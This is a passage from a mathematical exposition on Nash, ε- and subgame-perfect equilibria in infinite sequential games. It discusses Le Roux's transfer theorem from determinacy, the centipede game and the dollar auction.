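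### A game with no best outcome

A game can lack a Nash equilibrium even when no threats are possible. Le Roux and Pauly use a folklore example with one player, who may stop or continue at each step. If she stops after continuing n times, her payoff is n/(n+1), and if she never stops, it is 0. Since stopping one step later always gives her a higher payoff, she has no best strategy, and the game has no equilibrium.

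With one player there are no other strategies to hold fixed, so an equilibrium is simply a strategy whose outcome she cannot improve on. Whatever she plans here, she can improve on it:

- If she plans to stop after n steps, waiting one more step raises her payoff by 1/((n+1)(n+2)).
- If she plans never to stop, stopping after one step raises it from 0 to 1/2.

Her payoff can come as close to 1 as she likes, but no play gives her exactly 1. She has no best outcome, so the game has no equilibrium.

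Her preferences come from real-valued payoffs and contain no cycle, but they do contain an endless chain of improvements, 0 ≺ 1/2 ≺ 2/3 ≺ 3/4 and so on. The plays in which she stops later and later converge to the play in which she never stops, where her payoff drops to 0. If her payoff for never stopping were 1 instead, the payoff function would be continuous and never stopping would be an equilibrium, even though the chain would still be there. Le Roux and Pauly show that, in a wide class of games, this combination of endless improvement and a drop in payoff at the limit is the essential obstacle to a Nash equilibrium.

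Version 1 of the stopping game has a similar drop, since b would rather stop at any turn than never stop. But it has only three outcomes, so no player can keep improving forever, and it does have Nash equilibria.

### Equilibrium to within ε

In the one-player game, the gain from waiting one more step soon becomes negligible. If payoffs are real numbers, we can decide to ignore small gains. For ε ≥ 0, a profile s is an ε-Nash equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium for short, if every player i and every strategy tᵢ satisfy

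fᵢ(p(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) ≤ fᵢ(p(s)) + ε.

Brice uses this form, which is the ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium when ε = 0. When ε is positive, it matches the earlier description using the preference "better by more than ε". Every Nash equilibrium is then also an ε-equilibrium.

In the one-player game, stopping after 99 steps gives a payoff of 99/100 = 0.99. Every other strategy gives less than 1, so deviating gains less than 0.01. Stopping after 99 steps is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

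Stopping after 98 steps is not quite good enough. It pays 98/99, which falls short of 1 by 1/99, slightly more than 0.01. To gain more than 0.01, however, the player would have to wait a very long time. If she stops after k steps instead, her gain is

1/99 − 1/(k+1),

which exceeds 1/100 only when k+1 is larger than 9,900. So she would have to continue for at least 9,900 steps. A test that looked only one step ahead would have found a gain of 1/9,900 and let the strategy pass.

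Stopping after n steps is an ε-equilibrium exactly when 1/(n+1) ≤ ε. The game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, but none for ε = 0. Never stopping is the limit of these strategies as n grows, but it does not approximate an equilibrium, because its payoff is 0 and the player could gain almost 1 by stopping late enough.

The choice of ε depends on the scale of the payoffs. If we multiply every payoff in this game by 100, the player's ranking of outcomes stays the same, but a 0.01-equilibrium now requires at least 9,999 steps. In the stopping game all payoffs are whole numbers, so for any ε below 1 the ε-equilibria are just the Nash equilibria. At ε = 1, every profile of version 1 is an ε-equilibrium, because no player can gain more than 1 by deviating alone, even from τ, where b stops first and a gets her worst outcome.

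## When a Nash equilibrium exists

The earlier examples lack a Nash equilibrium for two different reasons. In an undetermined win/lose game, the loser always has another strategy that would have won. In the n/(n+1) game, the player always gains by waiting one step longer. Le Roux proved in his 2013 transfer theorem that, roughly, these are the only two obstacles to a Nash equilibrium.

### The transfer theorem

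Le Roux works in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of dependent choice, which is weaker than the full axiom of choice. Dependent choice permits an infinite sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the earlier ones.

Take an infinite sequential game and a collection Γ of sets of plays. The game has a Nash equilibrium if

- someone could well-order the set O of outcomes, that is, arrange it so that every non-empty subset has a first element;
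- no player i has an infinite ascending chain o₀ ≺ᵢ o₁ ≺ᵢ o₂ ≺ᵢ …;
- for every history h, every choice c and every set O′ of outcomes, Γ contains the set of plays that pass through h, continue with a choice other than c, and have an outcome in O′;
- every win/lose game with choices from C and a winning set in Γ is determined, whichever player owns which histories.

The theorem allows any number of outcomes, provided they can be well-ordered, which is always possible under the full axiom of choice. In practice the condition on Γ is much more restrictive, because O′ ranges over all sets of outcomes. If every play had its own outcome, Γ would have to contain every set of plays that leave h by a choice other than c, and under the axiom of choice some of those sets give undetermined games. If there are only countably many outcomes and Γ is closed under countable unions, it is enough to check each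 outcome separately.

### Guarantees

The proof first simplifies each player's preferences. An outcome gets rank 0 if player i prefers no other outcome to it. Otherwise, it gets the smallest rank above those of all the outcomes i prefers to it. The ranks are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Every outcome gets a rank because i's preferences have no infinite ascending chains. In the simplified preferences, i prefers outcomes of lower rank, and the well-ordering of O breaks ties.

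The new preference is a linear order that contains the old one, so any deviation that is profitable under the old preferences is also profitable under the new ones. An equilibrium for the new preferences is therefore also an equilibrium for the old ones. So we can assume that every player has a linear order in which each non-empty set of outcomes has a best element.

Suppose player i follows the strategy sᵢ from the history h onward, and the others may do anything. The guarantee gᵢ(h, sᵢ) is the set of outcomes that are at least as good for i as some outcome still possible:

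gᵢ(h, sᵢ) = {o : v(p) ≺ᵢ o or v(p) = o, for some play p through h that is consistent with sᵢ from h on}.

A smaller guarantee is better for i because it excludes more bad outcomes. The best guarantee Gᵢ(h) is the intersection of gᵢ(h, sᵢ) over all of i's strategies.

In the stopping game, if a stops at once, the only possible outcome is y. Her guarantee is {y, x}, which includes x because she prefers it to y, even though it can no longer occur. If she always continues, b may stop, so her guarantee is {z, y, x}. Her best guarantee is therefore {y, x}. At the history "continue", b's best guarantee is {z, y} in version 1, which he secures by stopping, and {x, y} in version 2, which he secures by never stopping.

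*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related notion for games in which finite automata define the preferences. It defines the value of a game for a player as the set of plays that the player can guarantee to improve upon.

Some strategy always attains the best guarantee. Each guarantee is an upper set: if it contains an outcome, it also contains everything i likes better. Of any two upper sets in a linear order, one contains the other. An infinite sequence of strictly shrinking upper sets is impossible, since we could pick from each set an outcome missing from the next, and these outcomes would form an infinite ascending chain. So one of i's guarantees at h is the smallest, and it equals the intersection.

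### Building the play

We start with any strategy profile. If the strategy of the player who owns the empty history already secures that player's best guarantee there, we keep it. Otherwise, we replace it with one that does. We then follow the owner's choice to a history of length one and treat the owner of that history in the same way, replacing choices only from that history onward. Repeating this step forever produces a play p, and the profiles converge to a limit profile σ that induces p.

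No player revises infinitely often. A player's guarantee never grows, because fewer plays remain possible as the play gets longer. Each revision makes the guarantee strictly smaller, and we have just seen that this cannot happen infinitely many times. A later revision also preserves earlier guarantees, because it only replaces what the player secures deeper in the game with something at least as good.

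So at every history h along p, the owner i secures the best guarantee Gᵢ(h) under σ. The strategy of i allows the play p, so v(p) belongs to Gᵢ(h). This means the owner has no strategy from h onward that ensures an outcome better than v(p).

Le Roux shows why the rule against unnecessary revisions matters with the example of a single player who chooses 0 or 1 forever and wins unless every choice is 0. At any turn, she could adopt the strategy "0 until now, and 1 from the next turn on", which wins. If she adopted a new such strategy at every turn, each one would win, but their limit is to choose 0 forever, which loses.

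### Uniting against whoever leaves the play

The limit profile σ need not be an equilibrium. It gives us the play p, but we still need threats that deter players from deviating from p.

Let h be a history along p, and let i be its owner. Consider a win/lose game between i and all the other players, who act as one opponent. Player i wins if the play passes through h, leaves p there, and has an outcome that i prefers to v(p). The winning set is in Γ, so the game is determined. Player i has no winning strategy, because such a strategy would ensure an outcome better than v(p) from h onward.

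Since i has no winning strategy, the others have one by determinacy, which we denote tₕ. If i leaves p at h and the others use tₕ, the outcome is no better for i than v(p), whatever i does next. Without determinacy, i might have a successful reply to each of the others' plans, but need a different reply for each.

Let everyone follow p, and if a player leaves it at some history h, let all the others switch to tₕ. Suppose i alone changes strategy and the play changes. The new play first leaves p at some history h, where i must be the player who moves, since everyone else still follows p there. The others then switch to tₕ, and i gains nothing. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

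The argument requires every player to see who left p and where. In *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, Le Roux considers games without a tree of histories, in which players just pick strategies. With two players, determinacy still implies that a Nash equilibrium exists if there is a fixed bound on the length of ascending chains, or if both players have countably many strategies and there is no infinite ascending chain.

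The proof that a Nash equilibrium exists is short if the game is antagonistic, the preferences are linear and there are finitely many outcomes. Let P be the smallest upper set of outcomes that player 1 can enforce, and let m be the worst outcome in P for player 1. Player 1 cannot enforce P \ {m}, so by determinacy player 2 can restrict the outcome to m and the outcomes outside P. If player 1 enforces P and player 2 uses this strategy, the outcome is m, and neither player can do better by deviating alone. For three players, Le Roux gives counterexamples to the simplest versions of the transfer from determinacy to Nash equilibrium and leaves the general question open.

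### A game with three players

Player 1 may propose a deal or drop the matter. If player 1 proposes, player 2 may accept or refuse. After a refusal, players 1 and 3 take turns forever, starting with player 1, and each may hold out or give in. The outcome is "dropped" if player 1 drops the matter, "deal" if player 2 accepts, "concession" if someone gives in after a refusal, and "deadlock" if nobody ever does.

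| Player | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deadlock | dropped | concession | deal |
| 2 | deadlock | dropped | deal | concession |
| 3 | deadlock | dropped | deal | concession |

Suppose that in the starting profile player 1 drops the matter, player 2 would refuse a proposal, and players 1 and 3 would hold out forever.

At the empty history, player 1's guarantee is {dropped, concession, deal}. If player 1 instead proposes and plans to give in immediately after a refusal, the guarantee becomes {concession, deal}. Player 1 cannot secure more, since player 2 may refuse, so player 1 adopts this strategy. At the history "propose", player 2's plan to refuse leaves deadlock possible. Accepting gives the guarantee {deal, concession}, so player 2 switches to accepting. Nobody revises again, so the play p is "propose, accept" and its outcome is "deal".

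The limit profile is not an equilibrium. Player 1 now plans to give in after a refusal, so player 2 could refuse and get a concession.

The threat comes from the win/lose game in which player 2 wins by refusing and then getting a concession. Player 2 has no winning strategy, since after the refusal the outcome depends only on players 1 and 3. Together, they can win by holding out at every turn. Both must take part, because a single surrender gives player 2 the concession. No threat is needed against player 1, who could leave p only by dropping the matter and prefers the deal to that.

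In the resulting equilibrium, player 1 proposes and player 2 accepts. If player 2 refused, players 1 and 3 would hold out forever. This threat is meant to punish player 2, but players 1 and 3 also rank deadlock last, and player 3 has the same preferences as player 2.

In the stopping game, the same steps give y in both versions, because player a can secure {y, x} only by stopping at once. Version 2 also has an equilibrium at x, which these steps do not produce. The proof gives only one equilibrium play, and describing all of them requires other methods.

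### What fails without determinacy

The undetermined game of Gale and Stewart has only two outcomes, so it cannot have an infinite ascending chain. It fails only the determinacy assumption, which makes it a good test of what that assumption does.

In Mycielski's version of that game, neither player's winning set contains a perfect set. The plays that a strategy allows from any history form a perfect set, so neither player has a winning strategy from any history.

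The proof fails for this game. At every history, each strategy of each player leaves a loss possible, so all guarantees are the same and no player ever revises, whatever the starting profile. Suppose a wins the play p that the profile induces. As in the proof, b has no strategy that ensures a win after leaving p. But a has no strategy that prevents b from winning either, because b has a winning reply to each of a's strategies. The threat tₕ therefore does not exist, and the game has no equilibrium.

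The axiom of determinacy says that every alternating win/lose game with countably many choices is determined. It contradicts the full axiom of choice, so one advantage of proving the transfer theorem from dependent choice alone is that the theorem can be used together with determinacy. Under the axiom of determinacy, Le Roux shows that every infinite sequential game with countably many choices and countably many outcomes has a Nash equilibrium, however complicated the outcome function is, as long as no player's preferences have an infinite ascending chain.

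### Quasi-Borel games

Assuming the axiom of choice, the natural collection for Γ is the quasi-Borel sets. These are built with the same operations as the Borel sets, plus unions of any number of sets that lie inside disjoint open sets.

To see what the extra operation adds, suppose the first player can open with any real number r, and each opening leads to a different Borel game. If the complexity of these games is unbounded, the winning set of the whole game is not Borel. It is still quasi-Borel, because plays with different openings lie in disjoint open sets. The game is also determined, because either the first player can win after some opening or the second player has a winning strategy after every opening.

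Martin extended his theorem to quasi-Borel sets in 1990, but only for games in which the players strictly alternate. In the games behind the threats, one side may move several times in a row. Le Roux handles this with a well-known trick, inserting a dummy move for the opponent whenever a player would move twice in a row. The opponent loses by making any choice there except a prescribed one. The new winning set is still quasi-Borel, and a winning strategy in the new game gives one in the original game.

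The result is an exact characterization. Fix the players, a set C with at least two choices, a countable set O of outcomes, and the preferences. The following are equivalent:

- no player's preference contains an infinite ascending chain;
- every game with these ingredients in which each outcome has a quasi-Borel set of plays has a Nash equilibrium.

The transfer theorem gives one direction. For the other, suppose a player prefers outcomes in an infinite ascending chain o₀ ≺ o₁ ≺ o₂ ≺ …. Let this player move at every history, and fix a choice c. If the player always chooses c, the outcome is o₀. If the player first chooses something else after n choices of c, the outcome is oₙ₊₁. The player can always switch to a strategy with a better outcome, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. This construction generalizes the n/(n+1) game to an arbitrary chain.

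The characterization covers the earlier result for finite games, because an infinite ascending chain in a finite set of outcomes must contain a cycle. It also covers Martin's theorem, which is the case of two players and two outcomes. Le Roux remarks that set theorists may see the transfer theorem as a negative result, because determinacy already implies that equilibria exist under these assumptions about preferences. The existence of equilibria is therefore unlikely to give a finer measure of the complexity of sets than determinacy does.

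### Endless improvement and what happens in the limit

Real-valued payoffs often contain infinite ascending chains, but in a particular game such a chain may not prevent a Nash equilibrium. Le Roux and Pauly determine when it does, assuming that every preference is a strict weak order and that the outcome function is Borel-measurable. They examine how a chain's outcomes are arranged in the game tree, rather than forbidding chains altogether.

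Suppose p is a play along which player i owns the histories h₀, h₁, h₂, …, each longer than the one before. For each n, let qₙ be a play that follows p up to hₙ and leaves it there by i's choice. The plays qₙ converge to p. The limit condition is that

if v(qₙ) ≺ᵢ v(qₙ₊₁) for every n, then v(qₙ) ≺ᵢ v(p) for every n.

So if leaving later is always better than leaving earlier, never leaving must be better still.

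Pruning a game means forbidding some choices at some histories, while always leaving at least one. A game is finitely branching if it has finitely many choices at each history. Le Roux and Pauly prove that the limit condition holds for all players and all such plays exactly when every finitely branching pruning of the game has a Nash equilibrium.

To prove one direction, suppose the condition fails for some p and q₀, q₁, q₂, …. We can prune the game to just those plays, so that only player i has a real choice, which is whether and when to leave p. Every exit has a better one after it, and staying on p is worse than some exit, so the pruned game has no equilibrium.

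The other direction uses guarantees and threats as before, but two steps now need a new argument. A strictly shrinking sequence of guarantees is now possible, so it isn't obvious that any strategy attains the best guarantee. If i owns h and has finitely many choices, at least one of them leads to a history with the same best guarantee as h. Player i can attain this guarantee by following such choices and switching to a strategy that secures the best guarantee whenever one is available. If the players keep improving their guarantees forever along a play, the limit condition ensures that the outcome still belongs to all of those guarantees.

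In the n/(n+1) game, p is the play in which the player never stops. The exits give payoffs of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on, but p gives a payoff of 0, so the limit condition fails. If p gave a payoff of 1, the condition would hold.

Le Roux and Pauly also consider a version in which one early exit pays 2. This game has an equilibrium, in which the player takes the 2, even though the limit condition fails. If we prune that exit, the game no longer has an equilibrium. The condition is therefore necessary for all the prunings to have equilibria, but not for a particular game to have one.

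Without finite branching, a game may have no equilibrium even if the limit condition holds. Suppose a single player names a natural number n on the first move and receives n/(n+1), whatever happens afterwards. The limit condition holds because deviating after the first move does not change the payoff. Every finitely branching pruning has an equilibrium, in which the player names the largest of the finitely many numbers allowed. But the full game has none, because a larger number always gives a higher payoff.

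### Why partial orders break the proof

In the proof, players choose a strategy by comparing guarantees and then keep to it. This works when each player's preference is a strict weak order, but if it is only a partial order, a player may later regret an earlier decision.

The benevolent player prefers one payoff list to another only if nobody gets less and somebody gets more. Suppose this player can end the game with (1, 3, 0) or go on and choose between (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 0). Working backward, the player has no preference between the last two lists, so (1, 2, 1) is an acceptable choice. The player also has no preference between (1, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 1), so ending the game at once is acceptable too. But the player prefers (1, 4, 0) to (1, 3, 0) and could have reached it by going on, so the two acceptable choices together form a strategy that is not an equilibrium.

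The 2013 theorem avoids the problem by first extending every preference to a linear order. In the example, the extension must rank (1, 4, 0) above (1, 3, 0). Working backward then never ends at (1, 3, 0), regardless of where (1, 2, 1) is ranked.

Le Roux and Pauly explain why they cannot extend partial preferences to linear orders in the same way. The limit condition may hold for a partial order but fail for every linear order that extends it. The threats also require games to be determined when the winning set has the form "every outcome better than this one", and an extension may create complicated new sets of this kind. In the extreme case of a player with no preferences, every set of outcomes is an upper set. If each outcome also belongs to at most one play, the proof would require every set of plays to be determined, which contradicts the axiom of choice. This determinacy problem cannot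 arise with countably many outcomes, because any set of outcomes corresponds to a countable union of sets that are already in Γ.

### Rounding and approximate equilibria

We don't need the limit condition if we accept approximate equilibria. By the theorem of Mertens and Neyman mentioned earlier, games with finitely many players and bounded, Borel-measurable payoffs have ε-equilibria.

Rounding the payoffs gives a quick proof that an ε-equilibrium exists. Divide the range of payoffs into bands of width ε. Let the outcome of a play be the list of bands containing the players' payoffs, and let each player care only about reaching a higher band. Because the payoffs are bounded and there are finitely many players, there are finitely many lists. The plays that produce each list form a Borel set, so the transfer theorem gives the rounded game a Nash equilibrium. A player who deviates from it can't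 reach a higher band, so they gain less than ε in the original game. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium of that game.

For the n/(n+1) game and ε = 0.01, the top band contains the payoffs from 0.99 up to but not including 1. The equilibria of the rounded game are the strategies that stop after 99 steps or more, which are exactly the 0.01-equilibria found earlier.

The argument needs an upper bound on payoffs. If stopping after n steps gave a payoff of n, the player could always gain more than any given ε by waiting longer. The argument doesn't need a lower bound, because descending chains don't break it. Le Roux and Pauly extend the result to payoffs that are only bounded above and to countably many players. With infinitely many players there may be uncountably many lists of bands, so they use their own theorem instead of the 2013 one. The limit condition holds because no player can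 climb through infinitely many bands below an upper bound.

Mertens and Neyman used a more direct construction, which *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2010) describes roughly as follows. For each player i, consider an auxiliary game in which i tries to maximize i's payoff and everyone else tries to minimize it. By Martin's theorem this game has a value, which means that i can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to that number and the others can hold i to a payoff arbitrarily close to it. Each player begins with a strategy that is within ε/2 of optimal in their own auxiliary game. If i deviates, the others switch to a strategy within ε/2 of optimal against i. Staying on the play gives i at least the value minus ε/2, and deviating gives i at most the value plus ε/2, so i gains at most ε by deviating.

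*Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) calls this theorem "an important benchmark" for Blackwell games, in which players move simultaneously. Players may also randomize, so the others can't always tell whether someone has deviated. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) gives four proofs that ε-equilibria exist when each player has finitely many actions and the payoffs are bounded, Borel-measurable and unaffected by changes to finitely many moves. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) describes the existence of ε-equilibria for general Borel payoffs as an open question.

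### Payoffs that never drop in the limit

One class of payoffs gives exact equilibria without rounding. A payoff function f is upper semicontinuous if, whenever plays q₀, q₁, q₂, … converge to a play p,

f(p) ≥ lim sup f(qₙ).

An upper semicontinuous payoff can jump up in the limit but cannot drop. So if the payoffs f(qₙ) keep increasing, f(p) is at least as large as their limit and therefore larger than each of them, as the limit condition requires. Le Roux and Pauly conclude that a game with countably many players, finitely many choices and upper semicontinuous payoffs has a Nash equilibrium. Continuous payoffs are a special case.

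In the n/(n+1) game, the payoff drops in the limit and never jumps up, so it is lower semicontinuous. The game has no exact equilibrium, so lower semicontinuity is not enough to guarantee one. In version 1 of the stopping game, a's payoff is upper semicontinuous and b's is lower semicontinuous. The corollary does not apply, but the game still has equilibria because it has only three outcomes.

In all these results, the equilibrium may depend on empty threats, because the punishers "play without regard to their own payoffs", as Flesch and colleagues put it.

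## Subgame-perfect equilibrium

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965 to exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats. Under this test, the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that those strategies rule out.

### Subgames

The subgame at a history h is the game that remains once the players have made the choices in h. It has the same players, choices, outcomes and preferences as the whole game. Le Roux obtains its turn function dₕ and its outcome function vₕ by putting h in front of whatever happens next:

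- dₕ(k) = d(hk) for every finite sequence of choices k;
- vₕ(p) = v(hp) for every infinite sequence of choices p.

For each history h, a profile s of the whole game gives a profile sₕ of the subgame at h, defined by sₕ(k) = s(hk). The profile s is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) if every sₕ is a Nash equilibrium of its subgame.

The stopping game has infinitely many subgames, but they are of only three kinds. Once someone has stopped, the outcome can no longer change, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. If nobody has stopped and it is a's turn, the subgame is a copy of the whole game. If nobody has stopped and it is b's turn, the subgame is the same game with b moving first.

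### Improvement at any history

Le Roux and Pauly reach the same concept by changing the preferences and keeping the definition of Nash equilibrium. Write pʰ(s) for the play that s induces from h. Under the new preferences, player i prefers profile s′ to profile s exactly when

v(pʰ(s)) ≺ᵢ v(pʰ(s′)) for some history h.

The SPEs of the sequential game are then the Nash equilibria of the strategic-form game with these preferences. The printed definition lacks the second prime, so it compares the play of a profile with itself. Under this definition, no player would ever prefer one profile to another (unless some outcome satisfies o ≺ᵢ o), so every profile would be an SPE.

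To see that the corrected version agrees with the first definition, suppose s is not an SPE. Then at some history h, some player i has a strategy for the subgame that gives i a better outcome than sₕ does. Let i use that strategy from h onward and follow s everywhere else. The resulting profile differs from s only in i's choices, and i prefers it under the new preferences because it gives i a better outcome from h. So s is not a Nash equilibrium for those preferences.

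Conversely, suppose player i can change strategy to reach a profile that i prefers to s in the new sense. Then i gets a better outcome from some history h. The outcome from h depends only on choices at h and at histories that extend h. Restricted to those histories, i's new strategy is a profitable deviation in the subgame at h, so s is not an SPE.

The new preferences can contain cycles even when the original ones do not. In the stopping game, let b stop at every turn, and consider two strategies for a, one that stops only at her first turn and one that stops at every turn except her first. From the start, the first strategy gives her y and the second gives her z, so she prefers the first. From the history "continue, continue", the first gives her z and the second gives her y, so she prefers the second. Each of the two profiles is therefore better than the other under the new preferences,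 although a's ranking of the outcomes is linear.

Le Roux and Pauly mention in a footnote that giving the histories an order of priority and comparing profiles lexicographically could avoid such cycles, but they decided the complication was not worth it. Because of the cycles, one cannot find an SPE simply by applying a theorem that assumes acyclicity to the new preferences.

### Version 2 of the stopping game

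Every SPE is a Nash equilibrium, because the whole game is the subgame at the empty history. The converse fails in version 2 of the stopping game, where b ranks the outcomes z, x, y from worst to best. Both x and y are Nash equilibrium outcomes there, but only x is an SPE outcome.

In any SPE of version 2, b never stops. At any history at which he moves and nobody has stopped, stopping gives him z, his worst outcome. Continuing then and at all his later turns gives him y or x, depending on what a does, and he prefers both to z. Player a can therefore get x, her favourite outcome, from any history at which nobody has stopped by continuing forever, so she never stops either.

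The only candidate left is the profile in which both players always continue, and it is an SPE. As long as nobody has stopped, a is getting her favourite outcome, and b could only change the outcome from x to z. Version 2 therefore has exactly one SPE, ignoring choices after the first stop, which affect nothing.

| Profile | Outcome | Nash equilibrium of version 2? | First subgame in which it fails |
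|---|---|---|---|
| Both always continue | x | yes | none |
| σ: both always stop | y | yes | after 1 "continue" |
| σ′: like σ, but b continues at his first turn | y | yes | after 3 "continue" moves |
| a stops from her 3rd turn on, b from his 1,000th | y | yes | after 1,999 "continue" moves |
| τ: a always continues, b always stops | z | no | the whole game |

None of the equilibria with outcome y is an SPE, because they all depend on b's empty threat to stop. In the fourth row, b would not have to carry out the threat until his thousandth turn. That profile is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that starts earlier, but an SPE must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In version 1, b would rather stop than go on forever, so the first step of the proof does not apply, and that version has no SPE.

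### Reasons for the stricter test

Le Roux gives two reasons, one about people and one about engineered systems. When the players are people, an SPE rules out empty threats. The Nash equilibrium given in the previous section for the three-player game led to a deal only because players 1 and 3 threatened to hold out forever after a refusal, which neither would want to do. In every SPE, then, a refusal leads to a concession. Player 2 therefore refuses, and player 1 proposes anyway, since player 1 prefers a concession to dropping the matter. The outcome changes from "deal" to "concession", which players 2 and 3 both prefer.

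Requiring subgame perfection can also rule out a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone. In Brice's game of three positions in a row, the second player gains by moving on if the second position is reached, so in an SPE both players move on and get 1 instead of 0.

In an engineered system, an SPE is stable whatever the initial state. Suppose several programs share a network, and none gains by departing from the protocol when everything starts normally. A power cut or a corrupted message may put the network in a state that the protocol would never have produced. A Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that departing from the protocol is still unprofitable there, but an SPE does. This argument needs no assumption about how the system reached that state, which matters for the main objection to SPE as a theory of rational people.

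### Rational play after an irrational move

Critics of SPE usually base their arguments on the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced. Players a and b again take turns to stop or continue, but this game is finite. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) gives the following payoffs for a version with three turns each.

| | a stops at 1st turn | b stops at 1st turn | a stops at 2nd turn | b stops at 2nd turn | a stops at 3rd turn | b stops at 3rd turn | Nobody stops |
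|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Payoff to b | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

At his last turn, player b gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so he stops. Player a foresees this and stops on the turn before, getting 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so in the only SPE both players always stop. The game ends at once with payoffs of 2 and 1, although both players would get far more if they both continued to the end.

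Suppose a continues at her first turn. The argument for b to stop is that a, being rational, will stop at her next turn. But she has just made a move that, by the same argument, a rational player would not make. If b concludes that she may well continue again, he might continue too, hoping for 6 instead of 4. And if a can expect this, continuing may have been sensible, since she gets 4 by stopping at her second turn and only 2 by stopping at her first.

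Binmore raised this objection in 1987, claiming that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after someone had deviated. He later wrote that he believed this claim was generally accepted. He lists Reny and Stalnaker among the many authors who have since tried, with varying success, to treat the issue formally.

Aumann took the opposite view in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), where he proved that if the players have common knowledge of rationality, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof assumes that each player would choose rationally at all of his or her turns, even those the player knows will never come. Aumann calls this assumption substantive rationality, and the critics doubt it.

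In his 1998 note, Aumann showed that the centipede game needs only the weaker assumption of material rationality, which means choosing rationally at the turns that are actually reached. A choice is rational if, on reaching the turn, the player does not know of a strategy that would give a higher payoff. Among the courses of play compatible with common knowledge, at the start, of material rationality, there is a latest turn that any of them reaches. If this is not the first turn, then the player who moved just before it knew that the opponent would stop there. Stopping one turn earlier would have given that player a higher payoff, so continuing was not rational. The latest turn must therefore be the first one, and a stops immediately.

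This proof avoids the question of what a player would do after a surprise, but its scope is limited. Aumann points out that common knowledge of material rationality does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome. The proof also requires a latest turn that play can reach, which an infinite game may not have.

Part of the disagreement is about what "if this turn were reached" means. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the difference between Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's contrary result to their readings of this phrase, and builds a model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player must know that the players are rational at later turns, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. So b can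 regard a's first move as a mistake and still follow backward induction, provided he remains sure that she will not make another.

Whether b should remain sure that a is rational depends on whether he knows it or merely believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), "knowledge" in these models often means an attitude that is never wrong and that no new information can overturn. If b knows in this sense that a will be rational, nothing she does can make him doubt it. If he only believes it, he may change his mind. Binmore eventually accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that a suitable reinterpretation of knowledge can justify Aumann's claim. But this justification is limited, because real players have beliefs that a surprising move can change.

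The objection matters less in version 2 of the stopping game than in the centipede game. In the centipede game, b's decision depends on what he expects from a player who has just surprised him. In the stopping game it does not, because stopping gives b his worst outcome whatever a would do later. To dismiss b's threat, a only has to believe that b will not choose his worst outcome when he could avoid it for certain.

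### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik described the dollar auction in 1971. Two players take turns to raise their bids or give up. When one gives up, the other wins the object, but both must pay what they have bid. In *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021), the object is a dollar and each new bid costs 10 cents. We count money in units of 10 cents, so the object's value is v = 10.

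Suppose a moves first, and each player has bid n times. If a now gives up, she gets −n and b gets v − n. If she bids again and b gives up, she gets v − n − 1 and b gets −n.

| Who gives up | Payoff to a | Payoff to b |
|---|---|---|
| a at her 1st turn | 0 | 10 |
| b at his 1st turn | 9 | 0 |
| a at her 2nd turn | −1 | 9 |
| b at his 2nd turn | 8 | −1 |
| a at her 11th turn | −10 | 0 |
| b at his 11th turn | −1 | −10 |
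| Nobody | −∞ | −∞ |

The last row follows Capucci and colleagues. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2010) assign no payoff to endless bidding, arguing that no player could compute one. They accept a profile as an SPE only if it ends the auction from every history. Both conventions give the same equilibria here.

When v > 1, the profile in which both players give up at every turn is not a Nash equilibrium, and so not subgame perfect. Player a gets 0 by giving up at once, but if she makes one bid, b gives up and she gets v − 1. Lescanne and Perrinel were convinced that this profile was a Nash equilibrium until they failed to prove it in the proof assistant Coq.

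There are two SPEs in which one player always gives up and the other always bids. Giving up immediately is best against an opponent who will never give up, because further bids only add to one's loss. If the opponent will give up at the next turn, bidding is best because one more bid costs 1 and wins v. These arguments hold after every history, however much the players have already spent.

Abramsky and Winschel (2012) proved in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* that the auction has no other SPE. The following argument assumes v > 1 and the payoffs above.

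1. From every history, somebody eventually gives up. Otherwise either player could exchange −∞ for a finite loss.
2. Whoever gives up does so at his or her first opportunity, because waiting only makes the loss larger.
3. Suppose a player gives up at some turn, and consider what would happen if that player bid once more instead. If the opponent were the next to give up, step 2 says it would happen at once, and the extra bid would have gained v − 1. So the opponent must bid, and the same player must give up at the following turn. Repeating the argument shows that from then on this player always gives up and the opponent always bids.
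4. From the start of the game, by steps 1 and 2, either a gives up at her first turn, or she bids and b gives up at his. Step 3 then determines the rest of the profile.

In both SPEs the auction ends after at most one bid. If v = 1, an extra bid costs exactly what it wins, so step 3 fails, and the profile in which both players always give up is also an SPE.

### Can endless bidding be rational?

In experiments, people playing the dollar auction tend to keep bidding for a long time. Shubik called this a paradox, and later authors called the bidders irrational. According to Lescanne and Perrinel, these authors limited the players' money, solved the resulting finite game by backward induction, and assumed that the answer carried over to the infinite game.

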